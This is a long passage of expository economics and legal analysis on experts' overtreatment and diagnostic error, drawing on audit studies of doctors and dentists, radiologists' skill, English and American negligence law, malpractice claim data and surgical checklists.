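Some doctors in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh work in a public clinic for a salary and also treat fee-paying patients privately. In *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) sent actors posing as patients to public and private rural providers, and so could compare the care the same doctors gave in both settings. A doctor has the same medical knowledge in both, but these doctors did better in their private clinics on every measure of quality. At least part of the poor care in the public clinics therefore came from doctors who were able to do better, which in most cases probably means they were shirking.

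It could also mean that some doctors deliberately treat public patients badly, because a doctor who owns a private clinic gains financially if disappointed patients follow her there. The comparison cannot rule this out.

A salary, like equal mark-ups, pays the doctor the same whatever she recommends and however little she examines the patient. Private fees reward effort, but they also reward selling treatment. Das and colleagues found that providers who charged more completed more of the recommended questions and examinations and gave the correct treatment more often, but also gave more unnecessary treatment. Their working paper, *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (2015), suggests that the extra effort may be worth more to patients than the overtreatment costs them.

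Lack of knowledge still limited how often patients were treated correctly. Although the cases were textbook ones, only 42 per cent of actors across a representative sample received correct treatment, and the figure for qualified doctors was 50.7 per cent. Most private providers in the study had no medical qualification, yet they recommended the correct treatment as often as public providers did.

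### What training changed and what it left alone

If ignorance causes bad treatment, training should improve treatment. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of training informal health care providers in India*, tested this in West Bengal with 304 village practitioners, three-quarters of whom had no formal training. They offered a randomly chosen half a free course of 72 sessions over nine months. Afterwards, actors visited the practitioners' clinics, posing as patients with chest pain that suggested angina or breathing trouble that suggested asthma, or describing a child at home with diarrhoea. Neither the teachers nor the practitioners knew in advance which illnesses the researchers would use, so the course could not be tailored to those illnesses. For comparison, the actors also made 33 visits to the region's 11 public clinics, which have qualified doctors.

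| | Untrained practitioners | Trained practitioners | Public doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of visit | 3.3 min | 3.5 min | 1.7 min |
| Recommended questions and examinations completed | 27.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Correct treatment, with or without needless extras | 52.0% | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Some unnecessary or harmful medicine | 70.7% | 70.1% | 87.9% |
| Antibiotics | 47.7% | 48.5% | 66.7% |

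The course raised the rate of correct treatment by about 8 percentage points, even though the average practitioner attended only 56 per cent of the sessions. Das and colleagues estimate that full attendance would have raised it by 13 points, nearly to the level of the public doctors. The course had no measurable effect on unnecessary medicines, although reducing them was one of its stated aims.

The researchers blame how these practitioners earn their living. Patients paid a single price for the consultation and medicines together, and practitioners dispensed 83 per cent of all medicines themselves, having bought most of them from wholesalers. A practitioner loses no income by giving aspirin for chest pain, but he loses sales by withholding an antibiotic. On this reading, training corrected the honest errors but not the ones that made practitioners money.

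The table does not fully support that reading. The public doctors knew more and gave needless medicine more often than anyone else. A doctor who spends 1.7 minutes on a visit may prescribe several drugs in place of a diagnosis, and Das and colleagues also say that patients may want the drugs or that practitioners may sincerely believe in antibiotics. The trial could also have missed a small improvement. In a Chinese study described below, doctors who completed one percentage point more of the recommended questions and examinations prescribed antibiotics about 0.9 points less often. The course raised completion by 4 points, so the same relationship would imply a fall of just under 4 points in antibiotic prescribing. That is within the trial's margin of error, which runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 7.7.

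Patients seem to have noticed the difference. Trained practitioners saw between 0.8 and 1.8 more patients a day, depending on how the researchers counted, and did not clearly change their prices. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an expert gains from becoming more able only if clients can tell. These practitioners received no certificate, but some told patients why they closed two days a week.

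### Taking away the profit

A doctor who prescribes a useless antibiotic may be ignorant, may be giving the patient what she thinks he wants, or may be after the money. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, designed an experiment in Chinese hospitals to tell these apart. Hospitals there could add 15 per cent to the price of drugs and earned more than half of their revenue from selling them, and doctors' bonuses often depended on revenue. The researchers trained students to complain of the same mild flu-like symptoms, for which no antibiotic was appropriate, and sent a team of five to each hospital. One followed the basic script, and each of the others departed from it in one way:

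| What the patient did | Share prescribed antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63.3% |
| Gave the doctor a small gift, such as a pen | 50.0% |
| Showed that he knew when antibiotics are appropriate | 43.3% |
| Said he would buy any drugs elsewhere | 11.7% |
| Showed knowledge and said he would buy elsewhere | 8.3% |

Doctors who believed that the patient needed an antibiotic would have prescribed one wherever he planned to buy it. Prescriptions fell by more than four-fifths when the doctors could not profit from them, so most of these doctors knew that the drug was unnecessary, and prescribing it was fraud by the definition used here.

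The gift helps test the other explanations. A doctor who wants to return a favour will do what she thinks is good for the patient or what she thinks he wants. If she believed antibiotics would help him, or thought he wanted them, the pen should have led her to prescribe them more often, but she prescribed them less often. Patient demand could explain at most the 20-percentage-point fall in prescriptions when the patient showed that he did not want the drug, and perhaps less, since a patient who knows about antibiotics is also harder to cheat.

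Patients who said they would buy elsewhere received noticeably worse service. Part of the fall in prescribing may therefore reflect the indifference of doctors who expected to earn nothing from these patients, rather than the loss of a financial incentive to overprescribe. The pen result is evidence against indifference as the full explanation, because the pen improved service and reduced prescribing at the same time.

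*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of studies that use actors as patients, reports that the prescription rate in Currie, Lin and Meng's final 2014 article fell from 85 to 14 per cent. The starting rate is higher than in the working paper, but the proportional fall is about the same.

Lu (2014) presented the same patients to doctors in Beijing as insured or uninsured, and told the doctors that the patient would buy the drugs either at their hospital or elsewhere, in which case the doctors would not profit. The computer repair experiment, which also varied insurance, could not fully rule out that honest mechanics replaced doubtful parts only when somebody else was paying. In Lu's design, concern for the patient's costs should affect prescriptions wherever the patient buys the drugs, whereas greed should affect them only when the doctor's hospital sells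 the drugs. Doctors prescribed more expensive drugs for insured patients when their own hospital would make the sale. However, Currie and colleagues describe an early version of the study as fragile. It used only two testers, one of them Lu herself, and the result was no longer statistically significant without the cases in which both had visited the same doctor within a week.

### Taking away the need to diagnose

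Experiments that use easy cases, such as a mild cold, leave little room for honest error. *Diagnostic Ability and Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions* (Xue, Shi and colleagues, 2019) used harder ones. The researchers sent actors to 209 township health centres and 139 village clinics, the lowest levels of the health system, in three Chinese provinces. The actors presented a persistent cough and fever that on questioning pointed to tuberculosis, a small child's diarrhoea that pointed to a virus, or chest pain that pointed to angina. None of these patients should have received an antibiotic at that visit. Two to three weeks later, the researchers gave the same doctors the same cases as vignettes. If a doctor gave the wrong diagnosis, they revealed the correct one and asked how the doctor would treat it.

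| Situation | Antibiotics prescribed | Fall from the row above | What the fall reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced actor | 42% | | |
| Vignette | 30% | 12 points | Profit, patient pressure, lack of effort, missing drugs or equipment |
| Vignette with the diagnosis supplied | 10% | 20 points | Inability to reach the diagnosis |

The last 10 points come from doctors who prescribed an antibiotic even when they had identified the illness or the researchers had named it for them. So weak diagnosis accounts for nearly half of the wrong prescriptions, weak knowledge of treatment for about a quarter, and the gap between what doctors know and what they do for the remaining 29 per cent. Financial motives can explain only part of that 29 per cent, because other causes also contribute to it.

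The details are consistent with doctors prescribing antibiotics out of uncertainty. Doctors reached the right diagnosis in only 34 per cent of the vignettes, and those who did were far less likely to prescribe antibiotics. When they did not have to diagnose the illness themselves, the share of antibiotics that were broad-spectrum, meaning effective against many kinds of bacteria, fell from 91 to 53 per cent. Xue and colleagues conclude that antibiotics serve as a stopgap for doctors who do not know what is wrong. This is like fitting a new gearbox to every car, except that a new gearbox fixes either fault, while an antibiotic did not help any of these three patients.

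Doctors also gave the actors antibiotics more often when the complaint looked more like a bacterial infection. They did so in 64 per cent of visits for the tuberculosis case, 35 per cent for diarrhoea and 11 per cent for chest pain. If these doctors sold antibiotics to patients regardless of their symptoms, the chest pain figure should have been higher. But doctors who cheated only when they had a plausible excuse would produce the same pattern.

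The 29 per cent may understate the role of money for two reasons. First, a doctor who has sold antibiotics for every cough for twenty years may prescribe them in a vignette out of habit, without thinking of the profit, and the researchers would count this as ignorance. She may never have learned to recognize the exceptions because she had no financial reason to. Second, the causes overlap. If profit tempts a doctor only when the diagnosis is unclear, then either removing the profit or supplying the diagnosis would prevent the prescription, and the share attributed to each cause depends on whether the researchers remove the profit or the uncertainty first. Xue and colleagues never removed the profit in a real visit, and Currie and colleagues never supplied a diagnosis.

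### A patient with nothing wrong

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. According to Liu and colleagues, 28 per cent of the recommendations were for overtreatment. The study did not test the dentists' knowledge, so this figure does not separate dentists who misread a healthy tooth from those who read it correctly and recommended a filling anyway.

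The study does offer some evidence of motive, because dentists with more free appointments recommended unnecessary treatment more often. Schneider's similar finding in garages was ambiguous because his cars had real defects, and mechanics with more time may have found more of them. The test patient had no such problem to find, so a dentist who examined him for longer should have been less likely to diagnose one by mistake. The greater overtreatment by dentists with free appointments therefore suggests a financial motive. It does not show how much of the 28 per cent would have remained if these dentists had been fully booked.

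The researchers also varied how wealthy the patient looked. Dentists recommended overtreatment less often when he seemed well-off and did not signal any special knowledge. Honest misreadings of a tooth should not depend on how wealthy the patient looks, although a dentist might take more care when examining a patient she thinks is important.

### Skill and caution among radiologists

Radiologists who read chest X-rays differ widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) showed that a radiologist who diagnoses it far more often than her colleagues may be less skilled and behaving sensibly, rather than padding the figures or being overcautious, as an investigator might suspect. The data come from the US health service for military veterans, where radiologists draw a salary and have little to gain from an extra diagnosis.

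They treat each reading as two steps. The radiologist forms an impression of how likely pneumonia is, then calls the case positive if that likelihood exceeds her threshold. Her skill determines how well her impressions separate the sick from the healthy. The question is how to distinguish a low threshold from low skill when the hospital records only who received a diagnosis.

The answer depends on the fact that a patient's X-ray goes more or less by chance to whichever radiologist is available, so over time all of them see similar patients. The researchers also know which patients left without a diagnosis and turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. Suppose three radiologists each read 100 X-rays, and ten patients in each group are ill:

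| Radiologist | Called positive | Correct calls | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 12 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Skilled, with a lower threshold | 32 | 10 | 0 | 22 |
| Less skilled | 32 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

Lowering a threshold only adds calls, so it can turn a missed case into a correct call but can never create a new miss. The second radiologist may be just as skilled as the first and merely more cautious. Caution alone cannot explain the third radiologist's results, because she calls more cases than the first and also misses more. This conclusion does not require knowing how many patients were ill. The third radiologist makes 20 more calls than the first and catches one fewer ill patient, so she must have raised 21 more false alarms.

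Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, a pattern that differences in caution alone cannot produce. They estimate that differences in skill explain about two-fifths of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia.

The third radiologist may nevertheless be right to call so many cases. Suppose that a missed pneumonia does as much harm as ten false alarms, and that of her 100 patients, 12 look suspicious to her, 20 doubtful and 68 clear. Of these, 5, 3 and 2 respectively are ill. If she calls only the suspicious cases, she misses 5 patients and raises 7 false alarms, for a total harm of 57, counting each false alarm as 1. If she calls the doubtful cases as well, she misses 2 and raises 24 false alarms, and the total falls to 44. The skilled radiologist has few doubtful cases and does best with 12 calls, for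 a total of 13. Both care equally about their patients, but a rule that allowed each of them 12 calls would make the less skilled one's patients worse off. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu find that radiologists treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, that the less skilled ones therefore set lower thresholds, and that raising skill would do more good than imposing a uniform standard.

A radiologist has to know how good she is, like the less able experts in the model of Liu and colleagues, who sometimes do best to give every client the same remedy. The method separates error from caution but not honest error from shirking, because low "skill" here covers everything that makes an impression less informative. A talented radiologist who glances at each film for a few seconds looks the same in these data as a slow and careful one who lacks talent.

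### How much each cause contributes

| Setting | Problem | What the evidence attributes to each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospitals, mild flu-like illness | 63% prescribed antibiotics | Over four-fifths disappeared with the profit |
| Rural Chinese clinics, three harder cases | 42% prescribed antibiotics | Nearly half weak diagnosis, a quarter weak knowledge of treatment, 29% profit and other causes |
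| Village practitioners in West Bengal | 48% did not treat correctly; 71% gave needless medicine | Training removed about 8 of the 48 points and none of the needless medicine |
| Swiss dentists | 28% recommended overtreatment | Some profit motive, of unknown size |
| US radiologists | Large differences in diagnosis rates | About two-fifths of the variation due to skill |

The two Chinese experiments seem to contradict each other because they used cases of different difficulty. Currie and colleagues, who say that doctors do not prescribe antibiotics by mistake, chose easy cases, while Xue and colleagues chose hard ones. Similarly, in the computer repair experiments, mechanics almost always fixed an obvious fault but failed about a quarter of the time on an obscure one. The easier the diagnosis, the larger the share of mistreatment that must be deliberate, so we cannot infer much about fraud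 in tuberculosis treatment from the share measured on colds.

The payment rules may also have differed. Currie and colleagues note that after 2009 the government had begun to separate prescribing from dispensing at local clinics but not at hospitals. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* reports on a training trial in rural China that, unlike the course in West Bengal, reduced antibiotic prescribing, in its case for children with coughs and colds. China had by then adopted a policy against mark-ups on drugs, but traditional Chinese medicines were exempt. Township hospitals could still add 15 per cent or more to the price of these medicines, and doctors prescribed them to 80 per cent of the children. The researchers mention this margin as one possible reason, along with parents' requests for something to relieve the symptoms. The lack of profit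 on antibiotics may help explain why the two programmes had different results, but the Chinese trial also concentrated on one kind of illness, while the Indian course covered the whole of primary care.

*Weighing patient attributes in antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory tract infections*, a later study of doctors in Hubei province, argues that patient pressure has since replaced financial incentives as the main cause of overprescribing in China. If so, the four-fifths that Currie and colleagues measured applies to Chinese hospitals around 2011 but not today.

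Das and colleagues explain that actors can present only conditions that a healthy person can claim to have, that need no invasive examination, and that do not require a sick child to be present. Every visit is a first visit by a stranger, so the doctor has less reason to protect her reputation than she would with a neighbour. The cases in West Bengal were uncomplicated and pointed to the most obvious diagnosis, yet the qualified doctors treated a third of them incorrectly. Honest error is probably more common among patients whom actors cannot imitate.

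## Negligence law and the standard of care

The experiments in repair shops and clinics estimate how many experts in a group cheat. A judge has to decide about one expert and one client, often years later and without a comparison group. English and American courts treat dishonesty and carelessness as separate wrongs. A client who sues for deceit must show what the expert believed. A client who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove this, but must show that the expert's work fell below an acceptable level.

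### What the client has to prove

The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a claimant suing for deceit must prove fraud, meaning that the defendant made a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, without caring whether it was true. In the 1880s the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth had issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors took to be a formality, and the authorities refused it for most of the line. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares because of the prospectus, sued for deceit and lost because the directors had believed the statement. Making a statement on poor grounds may be evidence of fraud, since a judge may doubt that anyone really believed it, but if the belief was honest there is no fraud.

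Until *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a person who lost money by relying on careless advice usually had no claim unless he had a contract with the adviser. In that case, an advertising agency asked a bank about the credit of one of the bank's customers, received a favourable answer free of charge, and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords said that someone with special skill who takes responsibility for advice, knowing that another person will rely on it, owes that person a duty of care. The bank was not liable because it had given its answer "without responsibility", but this disclaimer would not have protected it if it had lied.

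A claimant in negligence has four things to prove on the balance of probabilities: that the expert owed him a duty of care, that her conduct fell below the standard of care (the level of skill and care that the law requires of a professional), that this caused his loss, and that the loss is of a kind for which courts award damages. Her intentions do not matter. The three mechanics who each recommended a new gearbox for a leaking seal would fare as follows:

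| What the mechanic did | Deceit | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the leaking seal and recommended a new gearbox anyway | Yes | Yes, though deceit is the more natural claim |
| Never opened the gearbox but believed it was broken | No, unless she did not care whether it was true | Yes |
| Inspected it for two hours and misread the metal particles | No | Only if a competent mechanic would have read them correctly |

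The mechanic who never opened the gearbox is close to the border between negligence and fraud. She is careless if she trusts her hunch, but reckless if she has no opinion and says whatever will end the conversation, and a court can treat that recklessness as fraud. She also commits fraud if she tells the client she opened the gearbox, because she knows this is false.

Many claims over diagnostic errors fail because the patient cannot prove that the error caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that the lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. The trial judge found that the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis. On that reasoning,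 a patient whose chance fell from 42 per cent to zero would also lose.

### Who sets the standard

Courts judge an expert against her competent peers, even if she did her best. A mechanic who tries hard but has less skill than an ordinary competent mechanic can therefore be negligent and liable for an honest error.

In England the test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants or restraint. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

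An expert is hard to sue under this test if a few respectable colleagues support what she did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old whose breathing failed after a doctor did not come to see him. The House of Lords ruled against the child's side and added the condition that the colleagues' opinion must have a logical basis. The judges expected this condition to matter only rarely.

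Both cases were about choosing a treatment, where reasonable doctors may weigh the risks differently. Diagnosis often has a right answer, since a tissue sample either contains cancer or does not. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist missed a skin cancer in a biopsy. The judge said the *Bolam* test fits such a case badly but considered himself bound to apply it, and he found the hospital liable.

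American courts have long been stricter with most trades than with doctors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried one, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. In medicine, however, lawyers agreed for most of the twentieth century that doctors' customary practice set the standard, according to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024). They reasoned that lay juries could not judge medicine for themselves and that doctors could be trusted to put patients before income.

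Letting medical custom define the standard of care works poorly for credence goods. A court that did so would have had to accept the useless but profitable antibiotics that Currie and colleagues found were commonly prescribed in Chinese hospitals. Peters gives American examples. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar prevents complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was receiving the recommended number of tests each year. As recently as 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". This standard can also penalize a doctor who adopts a better treatment before her colleagues do.

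In *Helling v Carey* (1974), an early departure from professional custom, the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma sooner. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to the disease, which the doctors diagnosed when she was 32. They had not measured her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40, among whom about one in 25,000 has glaucoma. The court ruled against them because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The state legislature soon passed a law meant to restore the old rule.

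Other states changed their standards more quietly. Peters reports that by 2000 about 40 per cent of them judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would have done, and that many others let expert witnesses testify to this while still claiming to follow custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first Restatement, or influential summary of the law, on medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, stress that the Restatement lets juries override a custom that falls short of contemporary standards and supports the use of evidence-based guidelines. It binds no state until that state's courts or legislature adopt it.

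Peters, who advised the drafters, had expected doctors' lawyers to resist the change, but the resistance came from the patients' side, because an early draft presumed that custom set the standard. The drafters removed the presumption, but their comments still describe prevailing practice as usually competent. They also chose not to define the standard simply as what a reasonable doctor would do, which Peters thinks would have had the same effect.

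The new wording may not protect clients from profitable overtreatment. It relies on what other doctors regard as competent, and their opinions may also be influenced by their income. Peters himself cites a finding that cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who do not.

### Errors of judgment

Experts often call their mistakes errors of judgment. In *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), a senior hospital doctor pulled on a baby's head with forceps five or six times before performing a caesarean section, and the child suffered severe brain damage. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that an error of judgment by a professional is not negligence. The House of Lords rejected that statement, but the child still lost because the evidence did not prove that the doctor had pulled too hard or too long. Lord Fraser said that calling something an error of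 judgment "tells us nothing about whether it is negligent or not". An error is not negligent if a reasonably competent doctor, acting with ordinary care, might have made it.

Many American trial judges used to tell juries that a doctor is not liable for an "honest" or "good faith" error. The supreme courts of Connecticut and Minnesota disapproved of this wording in the 1980s, and several others have followed. Jurors who hear the word "honest" may think that the patient has to prove bad faith, which is part of a claim for deceit, not negligence. Under such an instruction, the mechanic who never opened the gearbox would escape liability because she sincerely believed that it was broken. Washington still allows a milder version, under which a doctor is not liable for an error of judgment if she used reasonable care in reaching it. This version states the law accurately, but critics object that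 it repeats the standard of care in words that favour the defendant.

### How much care is reasonable

Learned Hand later put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

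B < P × L

Suppose a mechanic could diagnose a car with certainty by running a test that costs 10, but skips the test and does the cheap repair. There is a 40 per cent chance that the car has the major problem, in which case the client loses 150. The expected loss, P × L, is 60, six times the cost of the test, so skipping it is negligent.

The burden includes more than the price of the test, because the test prevents the loss only if the mechanic then does the expensive job on the cars that need it. That job costs 40 more for four cars in ten, or 16 on average, which brings the full burden to 26, still well below the expected loss of 60. Each major problem she finds saves 150 and costs 40 more to repair, a net gain of 110, so the test is worth its price of 10 only if more than about one car in eleven has the major problem.

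In *Helling v Carey*, the chance that a patient had the disease was one in 25,000. If the eye test cost, for illustration, $10, finding one case would cost $250,000, not counting follow-up of false alarms. Sight may well be worth that, but the court did not make the calculation. Judges and juries rarely have the numbers, and the formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding a case.

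The mechanic who fits a new gearbox in every car without testing is also negligent by the formula, because she saves the 10 that a test costs but wastes an average of 24 of each client's money. She is much less likely to be sued, however.

### What negligence law misses

Clients have little reason to complain about an unnecessary repair if the car works afterwards. Even a client who suspected overtreatment could hope to recover only a small sum, and litigation is expensive. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reports that the defence alone cost $52,521 on average in the American malpractice claims it examined.

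Negligence law therefore leaves the incentive to overtreat largely unchanged. A careful expert does earn more under it than under the penalty in the pricing models, which she owes whenever a cheap repair fails. Suppose a court accepts a diagnosis with 80 per cent precision as reasonable care. At equal mark-ups, a mechanic who makes that diagnosis earns 36.4 per client, compared with 32.4 under the penalty, because she owes nothing for her honest misses. But a mechanic who replaces every gearbox without testing it still earns 40.

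Clients also bear the losses from errors that careful experts make. In *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients*, Leape and colleagues (1991) had doctors review injuries caused by medical care. Management errors had contributed to 58 per cent of the injuries, and the reviewers attributed nearly half of those to negligence, so the patient would have had no claim in more than half of the cases involving error. Negligence accounted for a much higher share of injuries from diagnostic mishaps, 75 per cent. The remaining quarter of those patients would have no legal remedy even if every injured patient sued and every court judged correctly. The reviewers may also have judged harshly, since a missed diagnosis looks more obvious once the disease has become apparent.

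### Who sues, and whether they are right

Very few patients injured by negligence sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched hospital records from New York State in 1984 with malpractice claims. The doctors who read the records judged that negligence had injured 280 patients. Eight of them made a claim, or about 1.5 per cent when the sample is weighted to represent the state. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) used the same approach on 14,700 records from 1992 and found that 97 per cent of negligently injured patients did not sue. Patients aged 75 or over, the poor and those with minor injuries were the least likely to sue.

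A patient often cannot tell that his injury came from his treatment. A relapse, for example, may look like the natural course of the disease. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* (2010) mentions patients who sue just to learn whether anyone was negligent. They use the lawsuit as an expensive second opinion, so a patient whose claim turns out to be unfounded did not necessarily sue out of greed.

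In Utah and Colorado, 14 of the 18 claims that the researchers could match to a record involved no discernible negligence. The 2006 study, which reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, found no error in only 37 per cent. With just 18 claims, the true share in the Utah and Colorado study could plausibly be anywhere between 56 and 92 per cent. Its reviewers looked for negligence in hospital records, while the 2006 reviewers looked for error, a wider category, in the insurers' whole files, and usually had more evidence. Those files also recorded who had won, which may have swayed some reviewers.

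Insurers and courts decided these claims fairly well, paying 73 per cent of those that involved an error and 28 per cent of those that did not. Wrong decisions hurt patients more often than doctors, since 16 per cent of all claims involved an error but went unpaid, while 10 per cent involved no error but were paid. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and administrative costs, including lawyers' fees, came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

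Diagnosis was the hardest category to judge. Two doctors independently reviewed a tenth of the files, and the researchers measured how far they agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnosis. Excluding close calls raised the diagnosis score to 0.63, still the lowest of the four categories. So for many wrong diagnoses, even a trained doctor with the full file cannot reliably tell whether a competent colleague would have got it right.

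### Deterrence and defensive medicine

Lawsuits may still make experts more careful, even if most victims never bring one. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, calculate that a negligently injured patient is over 20 times more likely to claim than any other patient. But the incentive can be weak. In the Utah and Colorado figures, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed (2.5 per cent), and so did 14 of the other 14,539 (0.1 per cent). The ratio is about 26, but if hospitals had halved the number of negligent injuries, they would have prevented only about 2 of the 18 claims. Most of the benefit would have gone to patients, and the hospitals' legal bills would barely have changed.

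If damages deter carelessness, care should get worse when a state limits them. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, tested this with American data from 1979 to 2008 on deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth. Caps on compensation for pain and suffering made no reliable difference to any of them. The margin of error allows for hospital deaths from selected conditions being up to about 2 per cent lower in states without a cap. Other evidence is mixed. Frakes and Jena cite a 2008 study by Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, in which caps led to more preventable complications in childbirth, and a later study by Toshiaki Iizuka, who found this effect for some limits on liability but not for caps on pain and suffering.

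Frakes and Jena also examined what happened as many states, over these decades, stopped judging doctors by local custom and began to judge them by national practice. Quality rose substantially where the new rule demanded better care than before, and did not fall where it tolerated worse care. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) write more cautiously that quality "may improve" after such a change. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that local rates of surgery moved towards the national rate after the change, especially in rural counties. Where surgeons had operated more than the national average, that would mean fewer operations, which payments for failed treatment would not have achieved. However, the national rate is not necessarily the right one, and states that changed their rules may have differed from the others in ways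 that also affected care.

The usual argument against liability is that it leads to defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that protect the doctor from a lawsuit but do little for the patient. According to the 2014 paper, studies generally find that the extra spending that follows greater legal pressure seldom comes with significantly lower mortality. Mortality is a crude measure, though, because it does not capture benefits such as catching a cancer early enough to spare the patient an operation.

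Doctors' fear of juries seems to exceed the risk. Peters reports that doctors win about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers think they should lose, and 70 to 80 per cent of those that reviewers consider a toss-up. But a doctor deciding whether to order a scan cannot be sure that a jury would side with her, and even a lawsuit she wins means years of worry.

Frakes and Jena's explanation for the weak effect of caps also applies to defensive medicine. If custom is the standard, a doctor who does what her colleagues do has met it. The threat of a lawsuit leads her to do more only if she fears that a court will misjudge what her colleagues do. The extra care then comes from uncertainty about the court's judgment, so there is no reason to expect it to go where patients need it. If enough doctors order the same unnecessary scan to protect themselves, the scan becomes customary,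 and a doctor who leaves it out is at greater legal risk.

On this evidence, telling experts clearly what they must do improves their work more than increasing the penalty for failure. The new Restatement could help or hurt in this respect. It lets patients argue that a common but outdated treatment was incompetent, and it lets doctors cite a guideline to defend omitting a customary scan. But its standard is less predictable than one based on custom, at least until courts have decided enough cases, and doctors who cannot predict the standard have a reason to order the scan.

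## Checklists, time-outs and debiasing

Penalties and legal standards change what an expert has to fear. The mechanic who inspects a gearbox for two hours and misreads the metal particles is already trying to get it right. Doctors have developed several tools for experts like her, which take goodwill for granted and aim at accuracy:

| Tool | What the expert does | Error it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
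| Checklist | Confirms a fixed set of steps, aloud or on paper | Leaving out a step |
| List of diagnoses | Reads through the possible causes of a symptom before deciding | Never thinking of the right cause |
| Diagnostic time-out | Stops at a set point and asks what else it could be | Settling on the first answer |
| Structured reflection | Writes down the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, then ranks them | Overlooking evidence that does not fit |
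| Training against named biases | Learns the common errors of reasoning and habits that counter them | Making those errors unawares |

The best-known of them comes from surgery, where the surgeon has usually settled the diagnosis before anyone picks up the list.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgeon, nurses and anaesthetist confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They check the patient's identity, allergies and site of operation, whether the patient has had an antibiotic in the past hour, and whether the sponge and needle counts are complete. They also introduce themselves by name. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced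 with 3,955 treated after, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania.

Ontario then adopted a policy that encouraged all its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

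| | Pilot, before | Pilot, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario changes could easily be due to chance. For deaths, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving in the pilot. Children's operations in Ontario showed no benefit either. Complications occurred in 4.08 per cent of them before the checklist and 4.12 per cent after.

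Defenders of the checklist blame the way hospitals introduced it. Each pilot hospital had a local project leader, and the researchers visited every site and helped train the staff. In Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*, one defender says an operating room's culture does not change "if you do it as a tick-box exercise".

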